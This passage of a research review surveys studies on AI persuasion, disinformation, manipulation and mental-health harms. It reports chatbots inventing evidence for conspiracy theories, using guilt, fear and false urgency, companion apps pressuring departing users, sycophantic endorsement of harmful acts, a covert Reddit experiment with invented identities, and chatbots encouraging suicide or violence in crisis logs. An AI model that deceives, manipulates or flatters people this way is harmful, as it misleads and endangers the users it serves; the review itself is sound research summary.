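| Extra effect of an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |
| **Total** | **+1.03** | **−2.44** |

The AI system was better at making people doubt true news than at making them believe false news. The figures seem to compare wrong verdicts with correct ones, so they include the loss of good advice as well as the effect of bad advice. The change from people's initial beliefs would be smaller. The researchers also selected explanations for quality, so a propagandist who published the model's output unfiltered might be less persuasive.

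Explanations for false headlines were less convincing when they didn't logically support the verdict. People who thought they knew the subject well were slightly more likely to believe false headlines that came with a deceptive explanation. An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), has 1,192 participants because it includes people who rated trivia instead of news.

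Chatbots can also distort what people remember seeing. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery and divided them at random into four groups. One group went straight to a memory test. The other three first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One implied that the robbers had come by car, although they had walked. The researchers instructed the chatbot in the last group to agree with each answer and reinforce it, so it praised people who agreed that there was a car and added details about it.

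| Group | False memories right away | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Misleading questions in a survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Same questions from a scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Same questions from a language model that confirmed the answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details, not of the participants. Misleading questions raised the rate even in a survey, as decades of memory research would predict. The language model's replies raised it about 10 percentage points above the rate with the scripted chatbot. After a week, the gap between the language model group and the group without misleading questions had shrunk from 26 points to 16, because the second group had made more mistakes.

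This is good evidence that an agreeable chatbot can strengthen a false memory, which matters for anyone considering chatbots for witness interviews. It is less relevant to propaganda, which usually concerns events the audience never saw.

### Can chatbots talk people into conspiracy theories?

Earlier experiments found that a conversation with a chatbot can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The effect also appears when the theory is only days old. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) recruited 472 US adults soon after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 after the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, all of whom held conspiratorial views about the event. Those who discussed it with a chatbot told to change their minds believed the theory less afterwards than people who chatted about something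 else or read a fact sheet. One to two months later, only some analyses found that they also believed less in other conspiracy theories.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether the same method works in reverse. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory. The table shows the average change in belief.

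| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, true claims were not consistently more persuasive than false ones. One participant was 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. The participant's confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the false claims were corrected in a second conversation.

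The exception was GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Safeguards can depend greatly on the subject and the setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request for health disinformation in Modi and colleagues' test, but the newer Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where Costello and colleagues told it to.

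Requiring accurate claims reduced the effect by about two-thirds compared with standard GPT-4o. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory. It still persuaded some people with true statements, for example by leaving out context or placing unrelated facts side by side. A fact-checker would struggle to catch this, because each sentence might be accurate on its own.

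Other results are more reassuring. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Corrections also left people more sceptical than they had been at the start. But participants received the correction immediately, as research ethics required, so the experiments can't show how long a false belief would last without one. The participants were also unsure to begin with, and firm believers or sceptics might have moved less.

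The researchers also asked people in the fourth experiment to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it.

- After the chatbots argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points.
- After Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by about 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant.

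Nobody published these posts, but the difference suggests that people persuaded by a chatbot may be reluctant to spread the idea.

### Will AI make disinformation much worse?

People who expect AI to make disinformation much worse usually point first to the cost of producing it. In a 2024 report cited in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, the World Economic Forum named false and manipulated information as the greatest short-term global threat and stressed that AI-made content magnifies it. Repetition is one way AI could magnify the threat. People tend to find a claim more believable after seeing it several times, and campaigns already post the same message from many accounts. A language model could reword the message for each account, which would make the campaign look more like independent opinion.

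Sceptics reply that propagandists were never short of text. They are limited by distribution, since people have to come across the material, and by demand, since people have to want it and trust it. Costello and colleagues summarise research that supports part of this view, showing that people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones and that mass persuasion is difficult. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that the Russian and Iranian campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but the details of the campaigns support it.

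People who are alarmed about chatbot-written disinformation mostly cite evidence about what models can write and how people respond once they see it, while sceptics mostly cite evidence that few people seem to see it. Both can be right, because disinformation can persuade those who read it and still reach few people. If DC Weekly publishes 2.4 times as many articles but its readers spend no more time on the site, it won't necessarily mislead more of them.

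For ordinary posts and websites, the evidence so far favours the sceptics. AI-written comments drew little attention in the Iranian campaign, and neither Goldstein and colleagues nor Wack and colleagues found that AI made propaganda more persuasive. But the evidence on reach comes from only a handful of campaigns, so one large success could change this conclusion.

Their argument is weaker when chatbots themselves distribute the disinformation. NewsGuard's audits found that when few reliable sources cover a subject, planted articles can end up in popular chatbots' answers. Producing more articles could then increase the audience, even if hardly anyone visits the websites.

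Developers who wanted to spread disinformation would have no trouble reaching people, because millions already talk to their chatbots. Costello and colleagues warn that most of the models they tested would probably mislead users successfully if a developer instructed them to. Chatbots can also make long arguments tailored to one person, which human propagandists could never do on a large scale. None of the campaigns above tried to draw people into such conversations, so there is no field evidence on how many would take part or believe what they heard.

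Better data on reach probably exists, but different companies hold it. OpenAI can see what a banned account asked ChatGPT to write, and social media companies can see how many people viewed the resulting posts. Matching the two would show how many people each campaign reached. Finding out whether the posts changed anyone's beliefs would still require a survey of those viewers and of similar people who hadn't seen the posts.

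## Can chatbots manipulate people, and do they do it unasked?

Chatbots can change people's beliefs and choices in experiments, and they use manipulative tactics when told to. It is less clear that these tactics cause the changes. In the largest set of experiments on manipulation, a chatbot told to manipulate people usually did no better than one told only to argue for the same goal.

Some chatbots also pressure or flatter users who never asked for it. When a user says goodbye, companion apps often try to make them feel guilty or hint at something interesting to keep them talking. General assistants tend to take the user's side in a quarrel with someone else. Nearly all the evidence on effects comes from short sessions with paid participants, so it is unknown how much this changes people's lives.

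### How manipulation differs from persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion that tries to get around people's reasoning, whereas rational persuasion relies on facts and reasons. For example, a chatbot could rationally persuade someone to switch savings accounts by pointing out that the old account charges high fees, or manipulate them into switching by falsely warning that the offer ends tonight. Either way, the person may end up with the same account and the same confidence in it, so researchers can't tell from a survey taken afterwards which method the chatbot used.

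For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy". To show that manipulation worked, an experiment has to compare a manipulative chatbot with one that argues for the same thing honestly.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, notes that the meaning of manipulation is contested and differs between medicine, politics and law, though all three include deception or trickery. Akbulut and colleagues' definition requires a deliberate attempt to get around someone's reasoning, but it isn't obvious what "deliberate" means for a language model. Carroll and colleagues, as described by Zinke-Wehlmann, don't require that a designer intended the manipulation. A model can learn manipulative behaviour from its training text, or because its training rewards keeping users engaged.

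### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

The nine studies covered policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India, and all used Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned the 10,101 participants to one of three groups:

- One group read cards with one-sided arguments and didn't use a chatbot.
- One group talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal, such as getting them to oppose a policy. Its instructions told it not to deceive them or invent facts.
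- One group talked to a chatbot with the same kind of goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see an adviser and stake some bonus money on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, and could ask for advice or give up bonus money for a trial. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

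The table gives the share of participants who did what the cards or the chatbot argued for, calculated from the researchers' counts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Switched sides | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| Policy | Became much more convinced | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
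| Policy | Signed a petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
| Policy | Donated money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Switched sides | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| Finance | Became much more convinced | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| Finance | Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance | Staked money | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
| Health | Switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Health | Became much more convinced | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
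| Health | Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health | Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

People could switch sides only if they started out opposed, and could become more convinced only if they started out neutral or leaning in favor.

The chatbots did best against the cards in finance and worst in health, but this ranking depends partly on how persuasive the cards were. The odds of becoming much more convinced about an investment were 4.8 times as high with the manipulative chatbot as with the cards, in large part because the finance cards convinced only 17% of people. The health cards convinced 58%, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. The manipulative chatbot convinced more people about supplements (59%) than about funds (49%).

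Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely to commit money, even though fewer of them became more convinced. Most research on persuasion by chatbots uses British or American participants, so it may be a poor guide to other countries.

### Did the manipulative tactics work?

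Comparing the two chatbots is the best test of manipulation in these experiments. They differed significantly on only three of the 12 outcomes: becoming more convinced about a fund, becoming more convinced about a supplement, and switching supplements. Telling the chatbot to manipulate people made no detectable difference to the outcomes for petitions, donations, investments and trials.

Even the health results may not reflect manipulation, because the manipulative chatbot may have done better partly by being a better conversationalist. Participants found the chatbot with only a hidden goal less knowledgeable and less helpful on health than the manipulative one, and it did worse than the cards at convincing people. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safety training on health made that chatbot stick closely to the information in its instructions.

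The researchers also counted eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- blaming or maligning an outside group
- making people doubt their surroundings, such as the news media
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The chatbot used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. The instruction more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies but barely changed the results. People were less likely to accept the chatbot's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to accept it where the chatbot maligned a group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings.

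These are only correlations. A chatbot might use fear and guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make those tactics look worse than they are. The researchers also didn't correct for the large number of comparisons, so some of the links could be due to chance.

The counts are uncertain because another language model did the counting. Its labels matched those of experts on 95% of clear examples. On borderline replies, they matched those of two human raters only 57% of the time, though experts agreed with the model's labels more often than with those of ordinary raters. What counts as an appeal to fear is also partly a matter of opinion, since a chatbot that mentions flooding in an argument about climate policy might be frightening people or informing them.

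The 8.8% figure comes from conversations in which the researchers had told Gemini to persuade people. A better guide to how often it manipulates people unasked is a set of simulated conversations in which they told it simply to help a user decide. In those, 1.9% of replies contained a manipulative tactic. A language model played the user, and in the other conditions Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones (64.5% against 30.3%, for example), so the rate with real people might be lower still. The judge's mistakes could also account for much of a rate this low.

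### Experiments on political persuasion

Two large studies from late 2025 tested how much chatbots can shift political views. Both found that chatbots can persuade people with false claims, though neither set out to test manipulation.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The strongest standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, raised agreement by 11.8 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions could raise agreement by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who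 initially disagreed.

Chatbots were most persuasive when they gave facts, or what looked like facts. A chatbot told to provide plenty of information moved people's views 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing the issue in terms of people's moral values worked worse than giving the chatbot no particular strategy, and so did deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. These results don't fit the common fear that chatbots will persuade people by finding each person's psychological weak spot.

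Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade voters during real election campaigns in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Science in Poland, when the conversation was about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward Trump.

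The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where Scientific American reports that about 1,500 and 2,100 people took part, respectively. In Canada, people who had talked to a chatbot supporting the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, were 9.8 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who had talked to one supporting his rival, Mark Carney. When the researchers told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, most of the shift towards Poilievre disappeared. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) estimate that political advertising usually shifts votes by less than one percentage point.

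Experiments disagree on whether conversation makes AI messages more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive or tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the British experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Those experiments had tens of thousands of participants, so they could detect a difference that a smaller study might miss, but the topics and the design of the conversations could also explain the disagreement.

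### Persuasive chatbots and false claims

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the settings that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive settings, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

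The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. A chatbot that makes 25 claims in a conversation will run out of solid ones sooner than one that makes six. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it produced slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. If the false claims were a by-product, the results are hard to classify as manipulation. A voter who changes their mind because of an invented statistic has been misled, but Akbulut and colleagues' definition may not cover this if the model wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

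Lin and colleagues found that chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in the US, Canada and Poland. On a 100-point accuracy scale, the pro-Trump chatbot scored about 22 points below the pro-Harris one. The gaps in Canada and Poland were around five or six points. Twelve other models showed the same kind of gap when the researchers had them write an opening argument for each US candidate.

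An AI fact-checker produced these scores, so any bias in it would affect them. A politically balanced group of 801 Americans generally agreed with its verdicts on a sample of 80 statements. However, the fact-checker sometimes marked down opinions as if they were false. It gave zero to both a paragraph praising Trump's integrity and one praising Harris's, calling both biased. Accuracy scores are therefore less meaningful for arguments about character than for arguments about policy.

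People seem poor at noticing false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. It found almost no connection between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. The chatbots out-persuaded the debaters by 4.6 points.

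Speed and volume explain most of that advantage. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the chatbots wrote 294 almost instantly. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a chatbot or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral conversation, the chatbot raised the average donation by 21p and the fundraisers raised it by 7p. Few people would call that a harm, but a scammer could use the same ability to raise money for a fake charity.

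### How long does the effect last?

| Experiment | Time until the follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36% to 42% of the first effect |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | Over a month | About a third, by the main method |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |

The US election result is weaker than it looks. Lin and colleagues' main method measured how much of each person's initial change remained at the follow-up. A more direct test compares people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot with those who talked to the pro-Trump one. By that test, about a quarter of the effect on candidate preference remained, and the remaining difference between the groups could have been due to chance. The follow-up had fewer participants and a smaller effect to detect, so this doesn't show that the effect had vanished.

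The long follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues is more informative. Most of the change produced by the chatbot had gone, but what was left is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The chatbot also no longer had a detectable effect on giving. When participants made a new donation decision four and a half months later, those who had talked to it gave about as much as the others.

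### The covert experiment on Reddit

All these participants knew they were in a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid that limitation by experimenting on people who didn't know. From late 2024 to early 2025, they ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and give a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

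The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some accounts claimed to belong to a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a language model first guessed the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The forum's rules required users to disclose AI-written comments, but the researchers didn't. They also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

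The researchers wrote in a draft paper that the comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. They told the moderators about the experiment in 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators complained to the university and informed the forum. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

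The experiment was unethical because it used the kind of manipulation it was meant to study. It deceived people about who was talking to them, on subjects as painful as sexual assault, and gave them no chance to refuse. The researchers argued that the public needed to know how persuasive AI could be in real conditions, and that a person had checked each comment before it was posted. But checking for harmful wording didn't address the main deception, which was about who wrote the comments.

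The results are also hard to use as evidence. They haven't been peer reviewed, and the human comparison group included everyone who commented on the forum, however carelessly. People who post there have asked to be argued with, so they may be easier to persuade than most. Other AI accounts may also have taken part. Because the chatbot comments combined strong arguments with invented life stories, the delta rate doesn't show how much of the persuasion was manipulation.

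### Manipulation that the user didn't ask for

A chatbot may manipulate a user unasked because a company designed it to, or because the model learned the behaviour in training without anyone asking for it. Outsiders usually can't tell which has happened.

Companion apps provide the clearest example of chatbots manipulating people unasked. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 replies that six popular apps gave when users said goodbye. Roughly two in five used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking, such as expressing hurt that the user was leaving so soon, hinting at something more to show them, or ignoring the goodbye. One app, the wellness app Flourish, never did this, so a chatbot can be friendly without using these tactics.

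A language model played the departing user, so this test doesn't show how often the apps pressured real users. The researchers tested the effect on people separately, in experiments with 3,300 US adults. Manipulative farewells increased people's activity after they said goodbye by up to 14 times, but from a very low baseline, since someone who gets a plain goodbye has little reason to write more.

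People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves. The tactics also made them more likely to say they would stop using the app. A company that measures only session length could therefore adopt a tactic that loses it customers.

For *ChatbotManip* (2025), Contro, Deol and colleagues had people label 553 simulated conversations with general-purpose chatbots. The labellers found manipulation in about 84% of the conversations where the researchers had told the chatbot to manipulate. Chatbots told only to be persuasive also often used controversial tactics, including gaslighting (making someone doubt their own memory or judgement) and stoking fear.

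Akbulut and colleagues counted replies, while *ChatbotManip* counts conversations, which could explain most of the gap between their 30.3% and its 84%. If each of five replies had an independent 30.3% chance of containing a manipulative tactic, 84% of conversations would contain at least one (1 − 0.697⁵). The exact match is a coincidence, and the tactics probably cluster in certain conversations rather than occurring independently.

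Models can also write manipulation into other products. Zinke-Wehlmann describes a study in which Krauß and colleagues asked language models, in neutral terms, to create websites. The resulting sites consistently contained at least one deceptive design, such as a warning that an offer was about to run out or an option to decline that was hard to find. The models gave no warning about these designs, which they most likely copied from real shopping sites, where such designs are common. A small business owner who used such a site could mislead customers without meaning to, though the study didn't measure whether any customer was misled.

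### Does flattery affect people's judgement?

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate or safe. It can distort people's judgement by making them more confident in what they already think. It differs from most manipulation because the chatbot isn't pushing people towards a goal of its own.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or hurting someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot were more convinced afterward that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

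Participants also rated the flattering chatbot's answers as better and were more willing to use it again. Developers often train models on users' ratings, so this gives them an incentive to make chatbots flattering. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised, so the effect on actual friendships is unknown. Sycophancy may be more dangerous for someone developing a delusion, a risk the next section covers.

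### How often does this happen in ordinary use?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an answer. Sharma and McCain did the research at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The team used automated tools to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential" rather than manipulation as such. This means the risk that a conversation would lead the user to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really theirs, or to actions that went against their values.

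- Each severe form of disempowerment potential appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The most common was a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs.
- About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which isn't disempowerment in itself but makes it more likely.
- Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones.

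A rate below one in 1,000 can still involve many people. If a chatbot had ten million conversations a day and one in 2,000 carried a severe risk, that would be 5,000 conversations a day.

In most of the examples, the user asked for an answer and Claude gave one too readily, with little of the scheming that the word "manipulation" suggests. Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner. It gave them the wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait, and they seemed to send the messages unchanged. Others described a supposed plot against them, and Claude confirmed their suspicions. Claude also called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side of the story.

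The researchers measured potential harm because a chat log rarely shows what the user did next. In some conversations, though, the harm was visible. A few users came back to say they regretted sending a message Claude had written, because it didn't sound like them. Others had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed.

Moderate or severe cases seem to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. However, this trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, and the kind of people who rate them may have changed. In the same data, users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with disempowerment potential than to others. That fits the sycophancy experiments, where people preferred the chatbot that flattered them.

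These rates apply only to Claude, and the company that sells it helped measure them. Companion apps could well have higher rates, since their users mostly talk about feelings and relationships, but their makers haven't published a comparable study.

### Do the experiments apply to ordinary life?

Sceptics argue that the persuasion experiments overstate the danger because they supply an audience, which is the hardest part of persuasion. Participants are paid to discuss politics with a chatbot for about ten minutes. Few people would choose to do that, and those who did could close the window if they got bored or annoyed. Vargiu and Nai add that voters in a real campaign hear many competing messages and can ignore the ones they dislike. Hackenburg and colleagues make much the same point in both studies, and say that for mass persuasion the number of people reached can matter more than how persuasive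 each message is.

For example, if 2% of voters had a conversation with a chatbot that moved them by 3 points on average, the shift across the whole electorate would be 0.06 points. An advert a tenth as persuasive would produce a shift of 0.15 points if half the electorate saw it.

People may also discount a chatbot they think is partisan. In the experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics over three rounds of messages. It was less persuasive when people had reason to see it as politically biased. A chatbot that openly campaigned for one party could lose its influence over the other party's supporters.

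There are good replies to the sceptics. Participants in the election experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out, and this may have put them on guard. Someone who asks an assistant a neutral question has no such warning. As with disinformation, developers have less trouble reaching people, because people already use their chatbots. An experiment also tests only one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, while some people talk to the same companion chatbot every night. Krook argues that harm can build up over months through exchanges that each seem trivial, and that the EU's AI Act is unlikely to prevent it.

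The replies are plausible, but mostly about what could happen. Repeated use might strengthen a chatbot's effect, or people might learn to see through it. We can't tell which from the experiments, because the longest follow-ups checked on people months after a brief session, not after months of use.

Another limitation of the DeepMind experiments is that the choices were unfamiliar and the stakes were small. Participants had no strong feelings about two supplements they had just heard of, and they could lose at most a bonus of a few pounds or dollars. People would presumably be more careful with their life savings. On the other hand, the researchers tested no one in a crisis, and a frightened or lonely person may be much easier to manipulate than a paid volunteer.

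Researchers could run a better test without repeating the deception on Reddit. They could recruit people who already use a companion app and ask for permission to vary its behaviour over several months, without saying when or how. Half might get a plain goodbye each night and half the app's usual one. The researchers could then compare how long people stayed on the app, how much they slept, how much money they spent, and whether they were glad of the extra time. They would have to exclude people at high risk and stop if anyone got worse, so they would still learn little about the most vulnerable users.

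## Does chatbot use damage mental health?

Chatbots have probably made some people's mental illness worse, but nobody knows how many. Doctors have described patients whose delusions grew while a chatbot agreed with them. Two studies of medical records together found 66 patients whose condition may have worsened through chatbot use.

It is harder to tell whether chatbots make people lonely, depressed or dependent. Heavy users tend to be worse off, but they may use AI so much because they are distressed. In a study that followed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict later depression or anxiety.

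### What researchers have studied

Diel and colleagues give the broadest overview in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. They found 3,137 records in searches that ended in November 2025, kept 119 articles and sorted them into five groups.

| Group | Articles | Study designs | What remains unknown, according to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual work | 32 | Theory, editorials and narrative reviews | How often the harms occur and how badly they affect users |
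| Mental health support | 29 | 18 tests with written cases, 5 interview studies, 4 reviews, 2 studies of patients' chats, and 1 each of forum analysis, case report, survey and experiment | Whether bad replies make anyone's mental health worse |
| Cognitive overreliance | 15 | 5 correlational studies, 4 interview studies, 3 experiments, 3 reviews, 1 survey and 1 quasi-experiment | Long-term effects, and whether chatbots differ from tools such as calculators |
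| Dependence | 36 | 19 one-time correlational studies, 6 interview studies, 4 forum analyses, 3 surveys, 3 reviews, 2 conceptual articles, and 1 each of written-case test, long-term study and experiment | What causes what, and whether the questionnaires measure a real disorder |
| Psychosis | 7 | 6 conceptual articles and 1 test with written cases | Whether a chatbot that agrees with a delusion affects real patients |

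The designs in three of the groups add up to more than the number of articles, presumably because some articles used more than one.

Forty of the 119 articles in Diel and colleagues' review are conceptual, including nearly all of those on psychosis. Of the 32 general conceptual articles, 13 raise data privacy and nine raise severe cases such as suicide and psychosis, but these counts mainly reflect what their authors worry about. The review deliberately excluded research on benefits and didn't grade the quality of the studies, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

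The reviewers consider the evidence strongest for cognitive overreliance, which means leaving so much thinking to a chatbot that one's own skills suffer. In a few experiments, people who had used a chatbot for a task did worse on later tasks, but results on critical thinking are mixed. Of the harms in the review, this one is also the least connected to mental health, because writing a weaker essay after relying on ChatGPT is not a mental illness.

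### How chatbots answer people in crisis

In the 18 tests with written cases, researchers typically sent a chatbot messages from an invented person in trouble and compared the replies with clinical standards or experts' judgments. The chatbots usually gave adequate safety information when asked about suicide. But they sometimes over- or underestimated how serious a case was, and some replies were inconsistent or potentially harmful.

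The tests usually start a new chat, but a real user may have months of history with the chatbot, and replies can get worse as a conversation goes on. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes some users drifting towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, with no single tipping point. Like other output tests, these tests also don't measure harm, because nobody in distress reads the replies.

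The newest tests have the same limitation. *Sensing but not alerting* (Nouyed, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2026) simulated patients who ask ChatGPT about a skin complaint that may have a psychiatric cause, such as a false belief that parasites live in their skin. The study examined separately whether ChatGPT recognised the mental health concern and whether it recommended the right kind of specialist, since a chatbot can recognise a problem without directing the person to help.

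Developers run larger tests. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. In an automated test, 91% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standards, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI deliberately chose hard conversations, so the remaining 9% is not a failure rate for ordinary use. OpenAI also set the standards and tested its own product, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

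Some evidence comes from real crises. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed the chats of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers confirmed by hand that 69 of the users' messages expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 expressed thoughts of violence against others.

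| Chatbot's response | After suicidal messages | After violent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the person's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm, or referred a suicidal user to help | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or assisted harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

A response could fall into more than one row. In one place, the paper gives 17% instead of 33.3% for encouraging violence, possibly because of confusion with the 16.7% above it.

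These figures show that serious failures happen outside tests. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company, and the chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect his AI girlfriend and then take revenge. But all 19 people were in the study because something had gone badly wrong, so the percentages don't apply to suicidal or violent messages in general. Also, most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced as ChatGPT's default model.

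### Dependence and loneliness

Researchers usually measure dependence on chatbots by asking whether people feel upset without them or have tried and failed to cut down. Many of the questionnaires are adapted from ones about smartphones or the internet, and nobody has checked them against clinical diagnoses. Some also mix emotional attachment with practical reliance, so a programmer who can't work without ChatGPT might score as highly as someone who is in love with it. Diel and colleagues cite a survey in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence, a share so high that the survey may have counted a good deal of ordinary use as dependence.

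Most studies survey people only once. *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI*, a survey of medical students, found that those who scored higher for dependence also tended to score higher for stress, anxiety and depression, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.34. Dependence could cause distress, distress could cause dependence, or something else, such as exam pressure, could cause both.

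The purpose of chatbot use also seems to matter. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2026), a review, describes a study in which young adults who used AI for emotional support were more depressed and anxious than others, while those who used it for learning were less so. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of companion chatbot users, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Heavier users had smaller social networks, but they may have turned to chatbots because they already had few friends.

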